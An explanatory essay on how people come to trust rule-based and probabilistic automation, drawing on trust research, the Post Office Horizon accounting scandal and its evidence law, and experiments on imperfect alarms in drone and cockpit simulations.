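# Probabilistic and Deterministic Automation: Why Unpredictable Errors Cost a Machine Its Users' Trust

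## What separates a rule-based system from a probabilistic one

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes payroll programs, autopilots, spam filters and chatbots. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as a payroll rule that if an employee works more than forty hours in a week, the extra hours are paid at a higher rate. A probabilistic system produces estimates. For example, a spam filter estimates how likely a message is to be junk, and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution. Some of a probabilistic system's outputs will be wrong, though possibly very few.

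Rule-based and probabilistic systems fail in different ways, and their users have to cope in different ways. Psychologists and engineers were studying how people trust machines well before chatbots, mostly with autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. They found that some people trusted a machine too much and others too little, sometimes with serious consequences. Both mistakes are easier to make with a probabilistic system, because the user often cannot tell in advance which outputs will be wrong.

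"Probabilistic automation" is also a proposed replacement for the term "AI". In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) preferred it because "artificial intelligence" has no clear definition, and because they find that discussion improves once people talk about automating particular tasks. They asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictitious products, one described in human-like language ("artificial intelligence") and the other in plain language ("automatic pattern matching"), and found no overall difference in trust. Some individual products did better with one wording or the other, and the experiment did not test the label "probabilistic automation".

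### Repeatable, correct, readable

ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a course outline from an international body that certifies software testers, makes the usual distinction between conventional and AI-based software. In conventional software, developers write explicit step-by-step instructions, and this deterministic approach helps make the system's behaviour predictable and transparent. Most AI-based systems instead extract patterns from data and apply them to new inputs. Their results are not always predictable, and their models are hard to interpret because they may contain billions of numbers.

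The simple distinction between rule-based and probabilistic systems works as a first approximation, but it combines three properties that don't always occur together. Repeatability means that the same input produces the same output, correctness means that the output is right, and readability means that a person can look up the instructions behind it. A deterministic system repeats itself exactly as long as nothing inside it has changed, so a payroll program that gives a new answer after the tax tables change is still deterministic.

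A payroll program might apply the rule that hours above forty in a week earn one and a half times the normal rate. If a clerk enters 46 hours, the program calculates 49 hours' worth of pay every time. Anyone who doubts the figure can look up the rule and do the sum by hand.

Now suppose the programmer made the software close its books at the end of each month, so that a week straddling two months counts as two short weeks. The same 46 hours become, say, 20 and 26. Neither is above forty, so the employee loses three hours' pay. The program is as repeatable as before and its instructions are as readable, but the instructions are wrong. A clerk who runs the calculation again will get the same wrong figure and may well take that as confirmation.

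A spam filter with a fixed threshold is harder to classify because it is both deterministic and probabilistic. A typical filter learns from a large set of sorted mail how much weight to give each word as a sign of junk. It adds up the evidence in a new message and moves the message to the junk folder if the score passes, say, 0.9. The filter is deterministic because the same message gets the same score every time. It is also probabilistic because the score is an estimate, and some messages that score above 0.9 are legitimate. As for readability, somebody chose the threshold and can point to it, but nobody wrote the weights.

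A language model that samples its words has none of these three properties in the strict sense. It picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get several different answers, only some of which may be right, and the reason for a particular answer isn't written in any line of code.

| System | Same input, same output? | Correct? | Can a person read the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll rule | Yes | Yes, for the cases its authors foresaw | Yes |
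| Payroll rule with a bug | Yes | No, whenever the triggering conditions hold | Yes, if someone looks |
| Spam filter with a fixed threshold | Yes | At some rate | The threshold, but not the learned weights |
| Language model that samples | Not always | At some rate | No |

Automation is often described as a spectrum from deterministic to probabilistic, and the table roughly follows one. The further down the table a system is, the less a user can know in advance about its next output. Real systems also fall between the rows. A rule that picks one expense claim in ten at random for an audit is readable but not repeatable. A filter that keeps learning from its user's clicks gives the same output for the same input today, but may not next month. If an operator sets a language model's temperature, which governs how randomly it picks tokens, to zero, the model ought to give the same output for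 the same input.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's behavior repeatable, at least when the model works as an agent, using tools and other software to carry out a task in several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. All the models still showed low consistency, and an agent that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The researchers attributed the remaining variation to causes such as hardware rounding and server load. However, reasoning models do not expose the temperature setting, so ordinary sampling may explain part of their variation.

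Their measure of consistency shows why repeatability has to be measured separately from accuracy. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both be 80% accurate but differ in consistency. An agent that solves the same 80 tasks in a hundred on every run and always fails the other 20 has a consistency of 1, while one that solves each task on four runs out of five has a consistency of 0.36.

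### What each kind asks of its user

For its user, an agent that always fails the same 20 tasks is close to a rule-based system, because after a while the user knows which tasks not to give it.

In a rule-based system, an error recurs whenever its conditions recur, so the user only has to learn those conditions once. This predictability is mostly an advantage. Once a payroll office understands a month-end bug, for example, it can list and correct every affected payslip and confidently keep using the program for ordinary weeks.

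A rule covers only the cases its designers anticipated. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a thirty-year review, describes how older clinical software could intercept dangerous drug combinations automatically, yet relied on fixed rules and thresholds, gave no explicit measure of its uncertainty, and often needed a person to decide when the input was complex or unexpected. The user of a rule-based system therefore still has to judge whether a rule fits the case. Large programs also contain far more rules than any user will learn, but someone with access to the code can still trace an error to its cause.

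The user of a probabilistic system has to estimate how often it is right. If a system is right 98% of the time, a user who carefully checks fifty outputs has a better than one in three chance of finding no errors, and could easily conclude that it makes none. A rate measured in one setting also may not hold in another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge who marks the results. It recommends tying any published incident rate to a specific version of the measurement instead of treating it as a property of the model. A user's own tally from a few weeks of work is weaker evidence than a published rate.

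Then the user has to guess where the errors fall. Anyone can check whether a week straddles two months, the condition that triggers the payroll bug. A learned system's errors may have conditions too, but often not ones a person would think of. Rabanser and colleagues reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, along the lines of replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan", and found that some models were much more sensitive to this than others. Few users would have guessed that the same models would mostly cope well with outright technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding.

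Finally, any single output is either right or wrong, whatever the system's average success rate. A confidence score could help users decide which outputs to check if it meets two conditions. It should match the success rate, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that gives every answer 80% confidence and succeeds on 80% of its tasks meets the first condition but doesn't help its user choose which answers to check. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models had improved noticeably on the first condition. On the second, they had generally improved at simulated customer service but not at general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

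The same researchers conclude from aviation and nuclear engineering that a system whose failures people can predict is better than one that fails less often but unpredictably. This is convincing for a reactor but less so for a spam filter, since most people would accept a few surprises in exchange for less junk. The value of predictability depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can work around it.

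### Trust, and what it rests on

People hardly need trust when they understand a system completely, such as a sum they can do themselves. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation too changeable for fixed procedures. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

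Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system or leaving it to run unchecked. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on automation without trusting it. *Understanding Is Key* (2018), a study of trust in a real-world automation system, recounts experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to unreliable automation because they could not manage the plant by hand during faults. Heavy use of a system is therefore poor evidence that its users trust it.

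Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which trust in automation can rest. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended. A payroll clerk can trust payroll software on all three grounds if it has produced correct payslips for years, its rule matches the contract, and its designers built it for payroll.

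Users of a learned system mostly can't base their trust on its process, because there is no readable procedure to inspect. A general-purpose chatbot's purpose also gives them little basis for trust, since its makers intended it for almost anything, so they must rely mainly on its performance. Lee and See, drawing on research about trust between people, report that trust resting on several bases can be quite stable, while trust resting on only one can be volatile. They were not writing about language models, so applying their finding here is an inference, but it would explain why one bad answer from a chatbot can count for so much.

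Some researchers doubt that the framework fully applies to chatbots. The framework was developed around systems with bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which argues that it captures only part of how people respond to chatbots. *Why do we Trust Chatbots* (2026) contrasts industrial automation, where people expect mechanical correctness, with chatbots, where trust is often higher, forms faster and matches the system's real abilities less well. On that view, users may trust a chatbot before it has shown that it performs well.

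### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so calibrated trust can be low. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) describes a driver who expects the car to hand back control and gets ready to take the wheel. His trust is well calibrated, although the automation is about to reach its limit. A passenger who distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law has miscalibrated trust.

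Trusting a system beyond what it can do is likely to lead to misuse. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Both terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who defined misuse as overreliance and disuse as neglect or underuse, and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They also used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left working with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

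*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) measured misuse and disuse as percentages in an experiment on undersea threat detection. Software marked possible targets for a human operator, and some of these cues were wrong. Misuse was the share of wrong cues that the operator accepted, and disuse was the share of correct cues that the operator rejected.

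Under these definitions, an operator who cannot tell which of a probabilistic system's cues are correct can lower misuse only by raising disuse, and vice versa. Suppose 90 cues in 100 are correct. If he accepts every cue, misuse is 100% and disuse is zero. If he matches his acceptance to the system's record and takes 90% of cues at random, misuse is 90% and disuse is 10%. The two figures add up to 100% whatever share he accepts. He can use the system's average reliability to decide which error to prefer, but to eliminate both he needs some way to distinguish good cues from bad ones. A user who knows the conditions under which a rule fails can make that distinction, and can in principle bring both figures to zero.

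A person's trust in a chatbot can match its average capability and still lack what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Trust has high resolution when it rises and falls with differences in the system's capability. It has functional specificity when a person trusts one function or mode more than another, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

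Measuring calibration is awkward even for researchers, since they need independent evidence of how well the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) had no such evidence and instead asked users whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance. This measures how calibrated users feel, and an overtrusting user would presumably say that their trust was well matched.

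### Four stages of automation

Most systems combine rule-based and probabilistic parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system.

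The spam filter covers all four. It reads the message, computes a score, compares the score with the threshold and moves the message to a folder. Only the score is an estimate. The decision follows a rule as simple as the one for overtime, and the mailbox owner could take over that decision by asking the filter to flag suspicious messages without moving them.

Medication reconciliation, in which hospitals compare the medicines a patient really takes with those on record, can be divided into the same stages. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026), a review of AI tools for the job, matches parts of the task to the first three: assembling the patient's medication history, spotting discrepancies, and deciding what to do about them. The fourth stage would include updating the list or informing the care team. A tool that wrongly flags a discrepancy takes up some of a pharmacist's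 time. If the tool also settled discrepancies and updated the list by itself, the wrong entry would be in the record before anyone checked it.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each stage mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The same reliability can therefore be good enough at one stage and far too low at another. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a present-day agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

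## The Post Office Horizon accounts: rule-based software that was wrong and believed

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, most of whom run their branches under contract rather than as employees, entered every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should be holding. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, which the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to make up.

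Horizon added and subtracted according to rules that programmers had written, like the payroll program, rather than estimating, like the spam filter. Yet some of the shortfalls it showed did not exist, and for about sixteen years courts convicted subpostmasters based on them. In many cases the Post Office, which believed it had lost the money, both investigated the loss and prosecuted the suspect itself.

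Counts of the victims vary. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which draws on the first volume of the public inquiry's report, says about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* says about 1,000 were prosecuted, of whom 50 to 60 were not convicted, and 236 were sent to prison. The Post Office's own prosecutions are usually said to have led to more than 700 convictions, a figure Rowe repeats in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. In May 2024 the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions, according to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. By the end of September 2026 compensation had reached about £1.73 billion, shared among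 more than 14,000 claimants.

The inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025, mainly about the harm to subpostmasters and the slow payment of compensation. The Independent reports that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, could make errors, and that some employees knew its replacement had bugs too. Williams concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). He also saw a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

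The other five volumes will cover the system's history in chronological order, from its origins to 2026. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that he was still some months from finishing and would publish all five together. Police are concentrating on 15 suspects.

### A shortfall that came and went

One of Horizon's faults is named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, Scotland, where it caused trouble in 2005. The High Court examined this fault and many others in 2019, in a case that 555 subpostmasters had brought against the Post Office.

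In the original Horizon system, each terminal on a branch's counter kept its own copy of the records and sent new entries to the others. Branches divided their cash into separate stocks, roughly one per till. To move cash between tills, staff had to enter a transfer out of one stock and a transfer into the other.

Suppose a clerk takes £1,000 from one till and records the transfer out. A colleague puts the notes in a second till and accepts the transfer. Normally that acceptance reaches every terminal in the branch, and the transfer disappears from the list of waiting transfers. When the fault occurred, one terminal had stopped receiving entries from the others and still listed the transfer as waiting, so somebody could reasonably accept it a second time. The accounts now contained £1,000 going out and £2,000 coming in. Horizon therefore showed £1,000 more than the branch held, and at the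 next count the subpostmaster was £1,000 short.

The fault was in the underlying messaging software, and the arithmetic was correct at every step. The software used a lock to stop two processes from writing to the same records at once. Occasionally a lock failed to release, which cut the terminal off from neighbouring terminals until someone restarted it. This caused harm only if staff moved cash or stock during that time. A subpostmaster who suspected the transfer and tried it again the next morning would have seen it work correctly.

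Horizon was still deterministic, but its internal state included which terminals had lost their connection to each other, and clerks couldn't see this on the screen. The fault therefore seemed as erratic to them as a language model's errors. Fujitsu's support staff could read the terminals' logs, and they had known about the locking problem for years before a correction went out in 2006.

### The presumption that the computer was right

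A subpostmaster in court also faced a rule of evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts stated in it unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any malfunction had not affected the document or its accuracy.

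As computer evidence became more common, lawyers came to find this burdensome, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while Horizon was still new. The courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

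The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption lets the prosecution use a computer's output as evidence without first proving that the computer worked. If the defence shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was. In theory, this is a light burden for defendants, who only have to raise a doubt rather than prove a fault.

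Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to cast doubt on a system is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to it. To raise the Callendar Square fault, a subpostmaster would have had to know that terminals could lose touch with each other, suspect that this had happened on a particular afternoon, and obtain logs that Fujitsu held. The subpostmaster had only a printed total and less cash than it showed. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, argued in February 2026 that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She seems to be right in the case of a defendant who cannot get the system's logs.

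Section 69 may not have saved the Horizon defendants. Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler program called Capture, which ran on individual computers. In 1998, while section 69 was still in force, a court convicted one of its users, Patricia Owen, of stealing £6,000 and gave her a suspended prison sentence. She had pleaded not guilty. If Capture caused her shortfall, as her family argues in their appeal, the older, stricter rule did not protect her. A test of whether a computer was "operating properly" works only if somebody checks thoroughly, because a witness who has never heard of a fault can honestly tell a court that there was none.

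### Where reform stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed to exclude breathalyser readings, which fits the distinction poorly because a breathalyser calculates its result. That exclusion has a clearer practical motive, since drink-driving prosecutions are numerous and the ministry was worried about slowing the courts down.

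The main objection to reform is that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Ministers made this argument to the Lords in 2024. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, responded by asking how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to remain above the law. Both positions have some merit. Section 69 as written would today apply to every email and text message in a fraud trial, most of which nobody disputes.

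Chakrabarti first proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69, then withdrew it. On 10 March 2026 she returned with a more selective version. It would have abolished the presumption and made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This would have met much of the objection about volume, because the prosecution would have had to prove reliability only where it was seriously in dispute. She withdrew this amendment as well. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who campaigned for the subpostmasters for many years, had the impression from a meeting with the minister that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases. According to Parallel Parliament, he also described a letter in which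 the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.

The bill became law in April 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Victims come first in new justice law* does not list computer evidence among the main measures. Parliament has therefore left the presumption in place, and any change now depends on the rules of court.

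### Who trusted Horizon too much

Overtrust explains only part of what happened. Managers who knew about bugs but told courts that the data was sound were not trusting the machine too much. But prosecutions also need judges and juries to accept the figures, and most of them had no reason to deceive anyone. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who has written on the subject for the Bar Council, thinks people intuitively assume that computers are very reliable because they do such impressive things, so questioning them in court looks like a waste of time.

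The belief that a computer merely follows rules makes this worse, because if the machine adds up correctly and money is missing, it seems that a person must have taken it or made a mistake. In Lee and See's terms, people based their trust on process, meaning how the system worked, although hardly any of them could inspect it. They knew that Horizon followed rules and assumed that they therefore knew what it did.

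Horizon's shortfalls could be untrustworthy even though the system had a good record in everyday use, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 branches each draw up accounts twelve times a year, and a fault produces a false shortfall in one set of accounts out of 10,000. The software is right 99.99% of the time, but it still produces 12 false shortfalls among the year's 120,000 accounts. If 12 subpostmasters also steal from their tills that year, and every theft shows up as a shortfall, then half of the unexplained shortfalls are false. A prosecutor who treats each of them as proof of theft will be wrong half the time. A court needs to know how often the system is right *when it shows a shortfall*, and that depends on how common theft is as well as on how common bugs are. The same calculation applies to any system that searches for something rare.

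### What can be said for rule-based software

Defenders of conventional software can fairly reply that a fault like the one at Callendar Square has a cause that engineers can find and remove. Once engineers understand the lock, they can reproduce the error on demand, correct the faulty instructions and test the change under the same conditions. They can also search old records for the trace the error leaves, one transfer out matched by two transfers in, and list the branches that lost money. The Law Society of Ireland's *Call for review ‘computer-is-always-right' law* reports a criminal trial in which the prosecution relied on computer evidence and the case was abandoned when the discrepancies turned out to come from a problem with the database.

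By contrast, when a spam filter puts a hospital's appointment letter in the junk folder, its owner can easily reproduce the error, but there is no wrong instruction to correct. The learned weights that caused the error also help sort other messages correctly, so retraining the filter to let this letter through may cause it to misclassify another. The error also leaves no distinctive trace, so someone has to read through the junk folder to find the other letters that were misfiled.

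Only people who have the code and the logs, and are willing to look, can use this advantage of rule-based software. Fujitsu could trace Horizon's faults while subpostmasters were going to prison because of them. Faults also become harder to trace as time passes. Flinders reports that when forensic investigators studied Capture in 2024, decades after branches had used it, they could establish only a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls. Lord Arbuthnot doubted that its users would have kept documents for more than 25 years to support their appeals.

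Probabilistic systems raise a further problem for the law, because both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it depend on whether the computer was operating properly. For an accounting program, that is nearly the same as whether its figures are right, provided that the data and the programmed rules are correct. But a face-matching system can operate exactly as its makers intended and still name the wrong person in some cases. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) told the ministry that both versions of the law are outdated, partly for this reason, since police and prosecutors already use probabilistic systems to identify suspects and draft witness statements. They want legal scrutiny to increase with the complexity of the system, starting with simple rule-based devices. A defendant facing a false match would have no bug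 to look for, and would need to know how often the system is wrong about faces and photographs like the ones in the case.

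## Alarms in drones and cockpits: when a warning is sometimes false

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may soon come too close. The software's basic steps are to take each aircraft's position from radar, project its path a set time ahead, and raise the alert if the projected distance between the two falls below the required minimum (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*).

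Like the spam filter with a fixed threshold, this is a deterministic system whose output is an estimate, because the software can't determine what the pilots are about to do. Suppose two aircraft are heading for the same point, and one will turn away in 12 seconds. Software without access to the flight plan will warn of a conflict that was about to resolve itself. Predicting less far ahead could prevent this false alarm, but it would give controllers less time to deal with real conflicts.

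### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, describes this kind of trade-off. It sorts a detector's results into four groups. A hit is an alarm when there is danger, and a miss is silence when there is danger. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no danger, and a correct rejection is silence when there is no danger.

In the theory, a detector works like the spam filter and sounds the alarm when a score passes a threshold. Dangerous situations tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

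Sensitivity is the distance between the two sets of scores. To reduce both misses and false alarms, a designer has to raise it, for example with better sensors or more information. The usual measure is *d′* ("d-prime"), which equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. According to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), a detector that guesses has a *d′* of 0, and one with a *d′* of 5 is nearly perfect.

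Designers usually set the threshold low. In air traffic control a miss can end in a collision, while a false alarm may cost no more than an unnecessary descent. The drawback is the number of false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose an alarm judges 10,000 situations, of which 1% are dangerous, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
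| Dangerous | 95 hits | 5 misses | 100 |
| Safe | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,900 |

The alarm sounds 590 times and is right 95 of those times (16%). It is silent 9,410 times, and there is no danger in 99.9% of those cases. The calculation is the same as for Horizon's shortfalls. If 10% of the situations were dangerous, the same alarm would be right 68% of the times it sounded, and if half were dangerous, as in many laboratory experiments, 95%.

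The designer could raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 1%. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the hit rate would drop to about 83%. The system would give 83 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 46% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 17 dangers instead of 5.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on how people respond to warnings, argued in 2001 and 2004 that an operator's dependence on an alarm consists of compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than the one in the earlier sections. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend on how often the alarm is right when it sounds (16% in the example) and reliance on how often silence is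 right (99.9%).

An operator who followed this advice would leave the instruments alone until the alarm sounded, then check them, if there was time, before doing anything drastic. If false alarms became more frequent, he would respond to the alarm more slowly but would be no more anxious when it was silent. If the alarm began to miss dangers, he would watch the instruments more closely but still respond promptly whenever it sounded.

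### Drone pilots with imperfect alarms

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested these predictions on 39 student pilots at the University of Illinois. Each pilot flew a simulated drone and had three jobs. The main one was to fly to a target, inspect it through a camera and answer a question about it, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot searched the camera image for small camouflaged objects. The pilot also watched a set of gauges for failures in the drone's systems. There were ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

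One group had no alarm for these failures, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms the researchers rated 60% reliable, because each made four errors against ten failures. One alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told these pilots which kind of error to expect, but not how often it would happen.

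When a failure occurred at a quiet moment, every group noticed it, and all three alarms made pilots faster. The groups differed when a failure occurred while the pilot was busy examining a target:

| | No alarm | Always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Seconds to report a failure while busy | 11.5 | 4.8 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
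| Share of gaze on the gauges at quiet times | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the camera image at quiet times | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

Busy pilots did worse with either of the 60% reliable alarms than with no alarm, and false alarms did more harm than misses.

Eye tracking showed that when the miss-prone alarm sounded, busy pilots looked at the gauges after about 4 seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, and then seem to have spent about another 7 seconds checking that the failure was real. Misses reduced reliance on the alarm. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent more time watching the gauges than pilots who had no alarm.

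These results match Meyer's argument so far. But pilots whose alarm was prone to false warnings looked at the gauges twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm did, even though their alarm caught nine failures out of ten and they should have felt free to ignore the gauges while it was silent. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had caused a general distrust, but they couldn't be sure with only about ten pilots in each group and ten failures per pilot.

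Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a simpler experiment in which the alarms made many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. Two alarms were 60% reliable. One caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials, while the other never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures. Again, the students knew which kind of error to expect.

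The alarm that gave false alarms never missed anything, so students who had it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But in the seconds before any alarm, their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups that had a perfect alarm or none. They also took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm tracked poorly too, with an average error of 182, but they responded to their alarm as fast as the group with the perfect one. Misses had therefore reduced only students' reliance on the alarm when it was silent, while false alarms had also reduced their compliance when it sounded.

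### Why false alarms make people distrust silence

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that constant interruptions could make it hard to concentrate on tracking. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the miss-prone one in only 8. However, the effect would have to carry over into the silent periods, when the researchers measured it.

The second explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. An operator who checks the gauge and finds nothing wrong knows at once that the alarm was false, but may not notice a miss. Repeated false alarms could then annoy operators and lower their trust in the whole device, much as errors that look stupid to users do.

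The students' decisions were slower, which makes it less likely that they were looking at the gauge in advance to be ready for the alarm. Looking early would have been sensible, since an alarm was due in nine trials out of ten, but it should have made their decisions faster.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested the second explanation by making both kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty students in Israel looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Before each image, they saw either a red cue indicating that a 3 was present or a green cue indicating that it was not, and after each answer they learned whether they were right. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. The first group relied on the green cues, but the second gave them no weight, even though they were equally accurate in both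 groups.

In the other two groups, by contrast, compliance with red cues was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. False alarms therefore seem to undermine reliance even when misses are just as visible. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them less willing to do nothing. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

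Other experiments had results closer to Meyer's argument. In Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), 125 people did a tracking task while also looking for threats in a set of images. An imperfect aid helped them find the threats, but they could also check the images themselves. Participants adjusted their responses to the aid's alarms and to its silence independently, based on how often each was right.

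False alarms can even be worth having if the alarm misses fewer real conflicts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a steering task and a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, with a conflict alarm that was right 75% of the time. At a neutral threshold, the alarm gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts among 80 aircraft. In a second experiment, with a lower threshold, it gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts. Pilots complied less readily with the second alarm, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

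This seems to contradict the gauge experiment, but the alarms there were much more extreme. The one prone to false alarms sounded in 80% of the safe trials, while the cockpit alarm sounded for fewer than half of the harmless aircraft even at its lower threshold. A moderate number of false alarms may be acceptable if it means fewer misses, at least while people still respond to the alarm.

### Is an alarm that is right 70% of the time better than none?

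In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how unreliable an aid must be before it is worse than none. They pooled 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, say these came from 16 studies, though Schuler counts 20. Wickens and Dixon scored most comparisons 1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it did significant harm, and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, the share of all cases in which it was right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

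Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better without it. This harm is odd, because the people in these studies could see all the information they needed to do the job themselves and knew that the aid made mistakes, so they could have ignored it.

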